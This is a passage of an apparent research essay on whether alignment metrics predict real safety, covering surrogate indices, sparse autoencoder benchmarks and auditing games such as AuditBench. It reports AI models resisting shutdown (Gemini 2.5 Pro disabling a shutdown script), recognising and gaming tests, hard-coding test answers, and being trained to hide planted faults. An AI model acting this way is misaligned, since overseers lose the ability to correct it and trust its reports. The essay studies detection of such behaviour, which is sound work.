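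All ten versions of the index underestimated the effects on average, by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations. The average true effect was only 0.105, so the index typically missed about half of it or more. For the version the researchers studied most closely, the standard errors were 52% as large as those from the full trials. A precise estimate can be badly wrong because its standard error doesn't account for errors caused by false assumptions.

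Bernard and colleagues suggest two reasons for the underestimates. The surveys probably missed some of the ways the programmes helped, and prediction methods tend to pull forecasts towards the average, which shrinks the predicted gap between treated and untreated people.

The factors that affected the size of the error are less clear. The error was not significantly larger over longer periods. Complicated programmes had an average absolute error of 0.107, against 0.059 for simple ones, but with only 16 treatments the difference could be due to chance. The error also did not vary significantly with how well the index predicted individual outcomes, even though the correlation between prediction and outcome ranged from 0.016 to 0.92. A measure may predict who will do well without reflecting what the treatment changes. An alignment benchmark that correlates strongly with observed faults could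 have the same weakness.

These trials may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Researchers tend to follow people for many years when the early results look promising, and Bernard and colleagues fitted the index to each trial's own control group, which makes comparability much easier to satisfy. They suggest treating the estimates as a lower bound on a programme's benefits, but that would be risky in alignment. The people running a deworming programme had little reason to coach children for a follow-up survey, whereas alignment researchers often tune their methods against the tests that would go into the index, so the estimates could easily overstate the benefits.

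### Learning from many past experiments

With enough finished experiments, researchers can compare treatments instead of people. For each experiment, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the final outcome, then check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the final outcome. This comes closer to what a funder wants to know than a correlation between people does, because every data point is the effect of an intervention.

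*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* warns that there are rarely enough trials for this approach and that the resulting predictions can be very imprecise. The past treatments must also resemble the new one. Statins reduce both cholesterol and heart attacks. Combined hormone therapy also lowers cholesterol but increases cardiac events, which a hundred statin trials would not have revealed.

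Noise can also make a surrogate look better than it is. If researchers estimate a treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome from the same small sample, a treated group that happens to be unusually healthy will make both effects look better. Across many experiments, this can make the two estimates correlate even when the treatments do nothing. Measuring the surrogate in one random half of the sample and the outcome in the other half avoids this, but makes the estimates less precise.

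Athey and colleagues propose a public library of surrogate indices, in which researchers record the smallest set of early measures that has matched the long-term results of several studies. Each match would strengthen the case for using an index again, at least for similar treatments.

### An alignment case with invented numbers

Suppose that past models scoring 70 on a safety test showed faults in 10% of the conversations that reviewers later sampled from real use, and models scoring 90 showed them in 2%. A new training method raises a model's score from 70 to 90. The index predicts that the model's fault rate will fall from 10% to 2%.

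But half of the gain comes from evaluation awareness, meaning the model has become better at recognising the test, so only 10 points carry over to real use. If the fault rate falls evenly between scores of 70 and 90, the model behaves like an older one that scored 80, with faults in 6% of conversations. The fault rate has therefore fallen by 4 percentage points, half of what the index predicts.

Either surrogacy or comparability may have failed. If the method itself teaches the model to recognise tests, surrogacy fails, because a treated model will have more faults than an untreated one with the same score. If all recent models recognise tests, with or without the method, comparability fails, because a score of 90 no longer means what it did for older models. When no untreated recent model scores near 90, the developer cannot tell from the data which explanation is right. This matters because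 the developer should doubt the method if surrogacy failed and the test if comparability failed.

The error can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose a second method raises the score only to 84, but all of that gain is real, so the index correctly predicts a fall of 5.6 points. A funder who compares the predicted falls of 8 and 5.6 points will choose the first method, although its true effect is only 4 points.

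A second measure could help, such as a score on tests disguised well enough that the model doesn't recognise them. That score would rise only to 80. But researchers would also need disguised-test scores for older models to weight it correctly, and few people keep old models and tests usable.

Without such data, the funder can still ask how wrong the old relationship could be. Suppose reviewers accept the 10% figure for a score of 70, but think the 2% figure for a score of 90 could be off by up to 3 percentage points. The new fault rate would then be between 0% and 5%, a fall of 5 to 10 points. The true rate is 6%, so the reviewers would have been too confident. But because they had to state a limit, someone who knew about evaluation awareness could have challenged it.

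### Which parts alignment research can use now

Alignment researchers can run the experimental half of the method better than medical researchers can. They can copy a model, train some copies with a technique and others without it, and repeat this with different random seeds. Starting from copies of the same model removes most of the differences that random assignment has to balance out among patients.

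Researchers can also test the Prentice condition on model organisms, because the builders know which fault they planted. Suppose that among models scoring between 85 and 90 on a safety test, the planted fault survives in 12 of 20 trained with the new method and in 5 of 20 trained without it. The score is missing something the method does, so researchers should not use it to estimate the method's effect. If the fault survives about equally often in both groups, the score has passed a useful test, but only for planted faults and for that method.

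Researchers lack the older records needed to learn μ(S, X). They need many past models with both a score and a known final outcome, but few models have either. Suppose they had twelve released models whose scores had a standard deviation of 8 points and whose fault rates typically differed from the fitted line by 3 percentage points. Even if all three assumptions held, the 95% range for the predicted 8-point fall in the fault rate would run from a fall of about 3 points to the complete removal of the faults.

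Real records would be worse than this. Successive models from one developer share data and training methods, so twelve of them provide less information than twelve independent cases. Developers also define and count faults differently, and a rare catastrophic fault may not appear in any of the records. Researchers can't learn an index for a fault that is missing from the records, however many benchmark scores they collect, because they have no Y to learn it from.

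Developers could start storing the scores on a fixed set of tests for each release, along with the tests themselves, and counting faults in a random sample of real conversations after three months and after a year. The three-month count would probably be the most useful surrogate. When Bernard and colleagues let an algorithm choose early measures, it often chose an earlier reading of the outcome, such as income after four years to predict income after nine, or a necessary step towards it, such as enrolling in high school before university. But the three-month count would come too late to help developers decide whether to release the model.

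### Validating one link at a time

The team with the auditing tool can test each step in its chain against the next observable outcome, even though it can't test the tool's success on model organisms against harm avoided. It can check whether tools that find more planted faults also find more natural ones, then whether developers fix the faults that auditors report, and then whether the fixed models show fewer faults in early use. Each check takes months and draws on more cases than any estimate of final harm. If one fails, the team knows which step to work on.

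A chain of such checks can still mislead. The arrhythmia drugs suppressed irregular beats, and people with fewer irregular beats died less often. But the second finding was a correlation between people, and no experiment had tested whether reducing irregular beats prevented deaths.

Running a sound experiment at every step doesn't fully solve the problem, because the experiments may concern different kinds of fault. Suppose that auditors examine 100 models, each with one hidden fault, and that in a randomised trial they find 40 faults without the tool and 70 with it. A separate experiment, in which auditors withhold a random half of their findings for a few weeks, shows that reporting a fault leads developers to fix it 80% of the time. Multiplying the extra 30 faults by 0.8 gives 24 extra fixes. But the second experiment used faults found without the tool, which usually came with a transcript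 of the model misbehaving. The 30 extra faults appear only as suspicious patterns in the activations. Developers can't reproduce them and fix just 10%, so the tool leads to 3 extra fixes instead of 24.

Correlations are even less reliable in a chain. If a first measure correlates at 0.6 with a second, and the second correlates at 0.6 with a third, the correlation between the first and third can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. If the two known correlations are equal, each must exceed about 0.71 to guarantee that the first and third measures are positively correlated.

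The chain carries the effect from end to end if each outcome depends only on the one just before it, not on the method or anything earlier in the chain. This is the Prentice condition applied at every step. Each step must also hold for the same kinds of models and faults as the step before. Similarly, the 0.4 conditional probability of use by a developer in the team's original chain must refer to tools that work on natural faults, not to auditing tools in general.

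The team can reduce the risk by measuring how often developers fix the faults that auditors would have missed without the tool, rather than how often they fix reported faults in general. Where it can, it should also test across two steps at once, for example by giving the tool to a random half of a developer's audits and counting fixes in both halves. That comparison would have shown the 3 extra fixes without relying on the number of faults found. It would also include some side effects that the separate checks miss, such as auditors skipping an ordinary test because they spent so long on the tool's output.

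## What happened when the scores for sparse autoencoders were tested

Long before a developer tries a tool, its builders compare versions of it using technical scores. These scores come at the start of the chain and can mislead in the same ways as surrogates in medicine. SAEs are a good case because several groups have tested the scores used to compare them.

### How an SAE works and how researchers first scored it

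At one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, the activations for each token (a word or part of one) are a list of 2,304 numbers. An SAE converts this list, x, into a much longer list of feature strengths, h, almost all of them zero. It then rebuilds the original list by adding up one fixed direction for each active feature:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the basic design, training minimises

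L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction x̂. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, and raising λ makes fewer features active. The loss has no term for meaning, so training doesn't guarantee that each feature stands for one concept.

They first compared SAEs on three scores. The number of active features, written L0, is the average count of non-zero entries in h. Variance explained is the share of the variation in x that the reconstruction reproduces. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when it runs on x̂ instead of x:

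(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 2.5, 2.7 and 12.5, the score is an almost perfect 0.98, mainly because setting the activations to zero raises the loss so much. The reconstruction still raises the loss by 0.2, which means that the model typically gives the correct next token 18% less probability.

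A better reconstruction with the same number of active features shows that the SAE has kept more information, but not necessarily the information someone needs. If an SAE explains 95% of the variance and the concept an auditor cares about accounts for 1%, the missing 5% could include all of that concept, and an improvement to 96% might not recover it. Even a perfect reconstruction can be useless. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an SAE with unlimited features could use a single, separate feature for each activation, which would reproduce every activation without explaining any of them.

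### Eight metrics instead of one

SAEBench is a standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. Its eight metrics cover different things that people want from them.

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the language model still predicts text well using the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict where it is active |
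| Sparse probing | Whether a few features are enough to recognise a known concept, such as a profession |
| Feature absorption | Whether a feature has odd gaps because narrower features have taken over some of its cases |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still believes Parisians speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of one subject and leaves the rest |
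| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing features for gender stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one category harms only the classifier for that category |

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, learns a series of nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activations by itself. With 40 to 200 active features, it came first on five of the eight metrics, but two other designs reconstructed activations better, so anyone who compared only reconstruction would have chosen one of those instead.

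Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability, but most designs scored worse on absorption and on removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues decided against a combined score because any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide such trade-offs.

A high rank on SAEBench shows only that an SAE does better than other SAEs. On several of the tasks, simpler methods do better than any SAE, but SAEBench includes those tasks to cover more properties. The supervised metrics test only concepts that have labelled data, which are a small fraction of what a language model represents.

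### The test with random transformers

Before training, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has random weights and has learned nothing. If a score is supposed to show that an SAE has found what a model learned, it should be much lower for an SAE trained on a transformer with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

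The researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the normal version and several randomised versions of each. In one randomised version, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same average size and spread. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. In a control, they gave each occurrence of a token fresh noise as its embedding, so no consistent pattern remained.

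For each sparse autoencoder (SAE), a language model described 100 randomly chosen features. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marks matched the description. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction scores were also often similar for the two versions. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found that automated interpretability could distinguish trained transformers from random ones.

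A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because text has a lot of structure. A feature that is active only on the word "and" is easy to label, and the label predicts its activity almost perfectly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In randomised models it stayed low, so this measure showed a difference between trained and randomised models that the usual scores had not.

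The result from Heap and colleagues means that a high average interpretability score is weak evidence that an SAE has found learned computation, unless the same procedure gives a clearly lower score on a random network. For the invented team, readable labels on its tool's list would not show that the concepts reflect anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

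### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested six of the evaluations in SAEBench, which he had helped to build. He used repeat runs, synthetic data and snapshots taken during training to check for five properties that a good metric should have. It should track the SAE's true quality where that is known, rise during training, and give the same score when rerun with a different random seed. Differences between SAEs' scores should be much larger than the metric's noise, and changing a setting that shouldn't matter should not change the ranking.

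Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The table gives some of the results. Variation is the standard deviation divided by the average score. sae-probes is a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
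| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

Variation in Chanin's main table ranges from 0.2% to 23%, and a few settings in his appendix reach about 40%. Some of the largest percentages are large because the average score is close to zero. But for TPP with 50 features removed, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself.

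The last column answers a practical question: how far apart must two SAEs score, with one run each, before the gap is unlikely to be noise? If s is the standard deviation of a single score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Because Chanin estimated s from only five runs, he multiplies by 2.776, the 95% value of the t distribution with four degrees of freedom:

|Δ|* = 2.776 × s√2 ≈ 3.93 s

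Suppose a new SAE scores 0.41 on SCR with 500 features removed, and an old one scores 0.35. The threshold is 3.93 × 0.022 = 0.086, so the gap of 0.06 could easily be noise. With S runs of each SAE, the threshold becomes t × s√(2/S), where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. For three runs each this is about 2.27 s, or 0.050, and a gap of 0.06 between the averages would pass. (Chanin gives 1.6 s for three runs, which is lower than his own formula implies.)

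The threshold applies to one comparison at a time, so comparing two equally good SAEs on 34 metrics would, on average, produce one or two differences that pass by chance.

A precise metric can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with room for 4,096 features, on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features. He could then measure an SAE's quality directly by comparing the directions it had learned with the true ones.

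Sparse probing ranked the SAEs fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts the SAEs had room to learn. TPP had a correlation of about zero with 10 features removed. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 features removed. With 500 removed, its correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin also built a perfect SAE by copying in the true features. Even at SCR's standard setting of 10 features, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one.

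Chanin trained four SAEs of different designs on 1.5 billion tokens of text each and scored them at 28 points during training. With 500 features removed, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs at its standard setting. The metrics could still be valid, because longer training might improve reconstruction and make concepts harder to separate. But both metrics had also failed on synthetic data, which makes that explanation less convincing. Chanin advises against using either metric.

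He then trained four close variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each. Only 7 of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded the noise from training and scoring. Four of these are basic statistics such as reconstruction error, two are versions of sae-probes, and one is part of RAVEL. For nine metrics, a researcher who trained each variant once would have picked a different winner depending on which of the three seeds they used, though picking winners at random would produce about as many such cases.

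The most precise scores are therefore mostly the least informative about usefulness, and the best variant by those scores was not the best by the others. One variant had the best reconstruction error in all three runs, while another had the best result on sae-probes with five features in all three.

Even a metric that does well on these tests can miss a serious defect. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a working SAE, so that each feature added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The damaged SAE scored 0.881 on sae-probes, the same as the intact one, because sae-probes depends only on which features are active. The automated interpretability score didn't change either. SCR and TPP did detect the damage, despite their faults, with scores that fell to about zero. An SAE with random weights scored 0.745 on sae-probes, so 0.881 is less impressive than it looks.

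The audit weakens some of SAEBench's findings but does not overturn them. Matryoshka SAEs came first on five metrics, including SCR and TPP. Sparse probing did better in the audit than those two, and Chanin did not test absorption. His training and repeat-run tests mainly used one small language model and few seeds, so the exact figures may not apply to other models.

### Why Google DeepMind reduced its work on SAEs

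In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to do basic research on them. By 2025 the team had put a lot of effort into SAEs but could not tell how well they worked, because nobody knows a language model's true features. The team reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already help with some task that people cared about for other reasons.

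Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the raw activations, at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts (*Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*, 2025). They used 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 similar ones for validation. Another 3,850 came from different datasets and included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The team expected a classifier based on a few SAE features to do best on the unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

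Instead, the linear probe did better, with nearly perfect results on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers based on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training prompts. Those using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training on chat data improved the SAEs, but closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions to see whether the SAEs had discarded relevant information. The scores below give the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

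| Prompts | Score using raw activations | Loss using the original SAE's reconstruction | Loss after training the SAE on chat data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.0 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| Similar | 1.0 | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction looks almost as good as the original on familiar prompts. Most of the damage appears only on unfamiliar prompts, the ones a safety monitor most needs to handle. Testing reconstruction on ordinary text would not have revealed this.

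Smith and colleagues also describe how an average interpretability score can be gamed. Suppose an SAE has 32,768 features for activations of 2,304 numbers. It could use 2,304 uninterpretable features to do all the reconstruction and make each of the rest respond to one pair of neighbouring tokens. About 93% of its features would be easy to label, but the labels would not explain how the SAE reproduces most activations. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each feature by how often it is active.

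The team, which would not have changed its plans over one failed task, also cited negative results from other groups on probing, steering and unlearning. In the unlearning work, Farrell and colleagues had tried to remove knowledge from a model by suppressing features. SAEs had known faults such as absorption and missing concepts, and most of their successes were on narrow or contrived tasks. In an exchange that Marks copied under the report, a team member wrote that if SAEs were so good, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". The team stopped prioritizing basic SAE research and moved to other topics, including model organisms of deception. It advised people still working on SAEs to spend much less effort on improving reconstruction.

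The team continued to find SAEs useful for exploring data. While comparing its harmful and harmless prompts, it noticed that a question-mark feature separated them very well. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by detecting question marks. Correcting flaws found this way also helped the linear probe, so comparing the probe with SAEs slightly understates what SAEs contributed. The team remained interested in using SAEs to investigate puzzling behaviour and suggest explanations that other methods could test.

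But simpler methods may be able to do this too. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, first found that SAEs helped to identify accidental patterns and poor-quality data, then got similar results without them. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative. SAEs did outperform other methods on some individual datasets, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports no consistent gain from adding SAEs to combinations of other classifiers.

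### The defence of SAEs

Marks disputes what the harmful-intent task shows. He argues that even a perfect SAE, with a clear feature for everything in the activations, might not beat a linear probe on it. The experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on few concepts, which is a separate question from how good the SAE is. In his view, when a method that doesn't use interpretability wins, people should mostly conclude that the task didn't need interpretability.

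Another commenter suggested that the model may have its own concept that resembles harmful intent but differs from the labellers' concept. An SAE that found the model's concept would score lower than a probe trained on the human labels, but it would be more useful for predicting what the model will do.

A linear probe also needs labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a fault they haven't thought of. Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding such faults. He thinks more of it comes from cases where people know what worries them but have no data that isolates it, such as a model that gives users the answers they want instead of the ones it represents internally as true. Another commenter doubted that such cases would come up often, since researchers could put the same effort into creating the data.

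The DeepMind team accepts that it could have chosen better tasks. But it maintains that if people justify SAEs by their practical use, finishing far behind on a task that matters still counts against SAEs, though a close second would have been acceptable.

Marks is right that the probing result is weak evidence about whether SAEs describe a model's internal workings. But this defence is too easy if supporters can dismiss every failure afterwards by saying the task was the wrong one. They should name in advance a task on which SAEs should beat other methods, or a discovery that other methods could confirm. A funder can reasonably support SAE research as science on those terms, but should give it little credit for making deployment safer until it passes such a test.

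### A procedure for testing a technical score

The invented team can apply the same checks to its own tool. Suppose the team uses a language model to judge whether each planted fault appears among the first ten concepts the tool lists, and the tool's score is the share of model organisms with a match.

| Check | What the team does | Reason to distrust the score |
|---|---|---|
| Null model | Runs the tool with a random SAE, and on models with no planted fault | The judge reports matches almost as often |
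| Known truth | Gives the judge a correct list written by someone who knows the fault | The correct list doesn't score near the maximum |
| Repeat runs | Repeats the test with new questions and a retrained SAE | The score varies as much as the improvements the team hopes to see |
| External task | Checks whether higher-scoring versions help auditors find more faults | They don't |
| Simple baseline | Asks a language model to read the same answers and list unusual topics | It does as well for less money |

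If a simple baseline does as well as the tool, that is a reason to doubt the tool, even if the score is sound. The external task takes the most resources because it needs auditors, so the team should run it last.

The repeat runs also show how many runs the team needs. Suppose five runs of the current version give a standard deviation of 0.04. Comparing one run of each version would then reliably detect only a difference of 0.16 or more. If the team expects its next version to improve the score by 0.05, it needs seven runs of each version to bring that threshold below 0.05, assuming the standard deviation stays the same. Even then, a true improvement of 0.05 would fall short of the threshold almost half the time. The team may do better to add more varied model organisms, since Chanin credits the reliability of sae-probes partly to its much larger collection of datasets.

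## Tests of whether a method helps an auditor find hidden faults

The external task in that procedure comes closest to measuring what the invented team wants to know, which is whether auditors find more faults with the tool than without it. Researchers have run such tests since 2025, first with people as auditors and then with AI agents. Some tools did not help the auditor even though they revealed a fault quite clearly.

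### Choosing a task that would change a belief

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained how it now chooses projects. Researchers start with an account of how their work could help advanced AI turn out well, then pick a North Star, a problem on that path they want to help solve. That problem usually concerns future systems, so they also need a proxy task with a measurable result on today's models. A proxy task is good enough only if succeeding at it would make them believe they had made progress on the North Star.

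The team gives the example of catching an AI system that schemes against its developers. If the North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems, the proxy task could be an auditing game. If it is to detect deception, researchers could try to catch today's models lying in natural settings, for instance about having faked a test. But they would first have to find such cases and establish that the model was being deceptive. The team thinks it would be reasonable to postpone work on lie detection until better examples exist.

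An SAE's reconstruction error fails this test because the team sees no clear North Star for it. The invented team's model organisms pass narrowly, since success on them raises the estimated chance that the tool works on natural faults from 0.175 to 0.3.

The team also advises researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy task could diverge from its North Star. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the direction Anthropic subtracted might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour as well as to tests. Subtracting it could then have caused the misbehaviour instead of exposing it. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but calls it an important alternative to rule out.

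The measure researchers optimise also matters. Several steering vectors stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests without making it misbehave. If Anthropic's researchers had chosen the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, they would have learned little about the model from the resulting rate. The DeepMind team advises optimising only for suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, not for the misbehaviour rate.

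### Whether a project can pursue both understanding and a score

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post responding to DeepMind, argues that researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving a metric. Working with a model's internals is slow and expensive. If people judge this work by task scores, it has to compete with cheap methods that use only the model's inputs and outputs. Lines of research will then survive only if they beat those methods, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works, and people may eventually stop assessing understanding separately.

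The DeepMind team had already partly answered this, because some tasks themselves require understanding, such as predicting what a change will do. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. If so, stating that shutdown came first should stop the behaviour, and with that change Gemini always complied. The explanation may not cover other models, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted.

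Finding a model's hidden fault, as in an auditing game, can also serve as a task for testing a method, because it is close to what people usually mean by understanding the model.

These examples show that a measurable task can leave room for understanding. The worry about which research survives remains, because the team solved the shutdown puzzle by reading text and editing a prompt. A funder who wants to support work on model internals could ask researchers to predict results that people who only read the model's output would probably get wrong.

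### The first auditing game and the agents that repeated it

Marks and his co-authors published the first auditing game of this kind in 2025. They gave a language model the hidden goal of doing whatever gets high ratings from reward models, which are separate models that score answers during training. Four teams investigated without knowing the goal, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found it.

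Marks lists several strengths of this test model: it can state its goal but normally withholds it, some of its bad behaviour arose without direct training, and investigators could use any method and still fail. However, its complicated training made it strange in ways unrelated to the goal, and it was sometimes confused about what a reward model was.

The most serious flaw is that the test model's training data included documents that more or less described the goal. Anyone who found one knew most of the answer. The Google DeepMind team makes the same complaint and adds that some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search of the data. An auditor of a real model can't expect to find such documents.

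Games with human auditors are also hard to repeat, because nobody can play again after learning the answer. In July 2025, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents play the same game many times with different tools, and compared their success rates. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data seemed to help most. Marks thought this might be the strongest evidence so far that interpretability was becoming useful for alignment.

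But all of these runs used one test model, with its revealing documents. The researchers also had to tune the agents on the same model they used to evaluate them, which Marks calls "a massive no-no". An agent that does well on that model may not do well on others.

### Marks's proposed measure

In August 2025, Marks proposed that auditing researchers should see their job as building tools that raise an agent's success rate on a standard set of test models. A tool's score is the agent's success rate with the tool minus its rate without it, averaged across the set. Researchers have to agree on which models belong in the set, but not on how a good tool works.

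Under Marks's proposal, an agent would try each technique on the same models, so researchers could compare methods they had previously tested in different ways. One example is fuzzing, which adds random noise to a model's activations to see whether the model reveals something it would normally suppress. Researchers had tested fuzzing and two related techniques with separate evaluations, so their results didn't show which technique was best.

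Marks adds that good results would probably persuade him and his colleagues at Anthropic to use a technique in pre-release audits. The measure could therefore provide some evidence about L3, adoption by a developer, as well as L1. This is only one person's forecast, but the invented team has few other sources of direct evidence about L3.

Marks also says he was imagining several conditions that didn't yet exist. The field needed many more test models and would have to update them as AI systems changed. He claims, more cautiously, that success rate is the right kind of measure of progress.

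Researchers can also give the agent the answer without meaning to. Marks says that most of the work in an audit is forming the right hypothesis, which is then fairly easy to check. A researcher who knows that one test model sabotages the training of its successor may nudge the agent towards looking for sabotage while improving the agent's instructions. The agent will then seem better at auditing than it is.

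### What AuditBench found

AuditBench, which Marks co-authored, provides much of what the proposal lacked. To make its 56 model organisms, Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 faults in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They trained half the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the fault, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the fault.

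They also used two methods to stop the models confessing. The milder one trained a model on answers with the confession removed. The stricter one also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under test in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the fault, and the run counted as a success if a language model judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and configuration, for a total of 896 runs per configuration and 11,648 overall.

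| Tool added to chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A second model writes many varied openings, and the tested model continues them as plain text | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The second model sets up many conversations, and the tested model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The second model starts many answers, and the tested model has to continue them | 51.6% |
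| The same three techniques without a helper | The agent has to write each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | The agent reads 50 summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The agent sees each normal answer beside one produced with an "honesty" direction added to the activations | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the first three techniques were no better than chat alone, but with it they gained about 17 to 23 percentage points. A success rate therefore reflects how a technique is packaged as well as the technique itself. If the invented team's tool fails such a test, the underlying method may still be sound.

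Allowing ten guesses is generous. A developer would soon stop listening to a real auditor who reported ten suspicions, nine of them false. The scores measure how often the agent included the right answer, but not how well it could tell that answer from its other guesses.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the fault into the model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with milder training against confessing, but only 22.2% on models trained on conversations with stricter training. In the latter group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

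Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The tool makes a model continue plain text, which suits models that learned their fault from plain text. A benchmark with only the document-trained models would have made the tool look far more reliable than it is, and nobody knows which kind of training best resembles the way real faults arise.

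The five tools that read or change a model's internals helped mainly with the easiest group of models, where they averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained with the stricter method against confession, the tools averaged 3.5 points below chat alone for document-trained models and 3.8 points below for the others.

SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they did help with one model, whose hidden fault was scepticism about AI regulation. The agent found this fault in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an SAE. But it found the fault in 14 or 15 runs with each of three other tools, and the model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used while developing their tools.

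### Why good evidence often didn't help

Running the full agent for every design decision was too expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools by themselves. In one test, a language model read a tool's output and guessed ten possible faults. In the other, a language model that already knew the fault judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well in these tests but didn't improve the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three reasons for it.

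Agents often failed to use a good tool, or used it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. When agents could write the beginning of a model's answer, they often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway.

A tool could also distract the agent from questioning the model, even when questioning already worked. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.

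The third reason was that agents saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. An SAE showed a feature for the format of programming-contest problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

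Honesty steering shows how a quick test can mislead a tool's builders. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the steering strength partly by how often the judge, which had been told the hidden fault, rated the output as strong evidence. The judge could ignore false confessions, but the agent had no way to recognise them, and it did worse with honesty steering than with any other tool.

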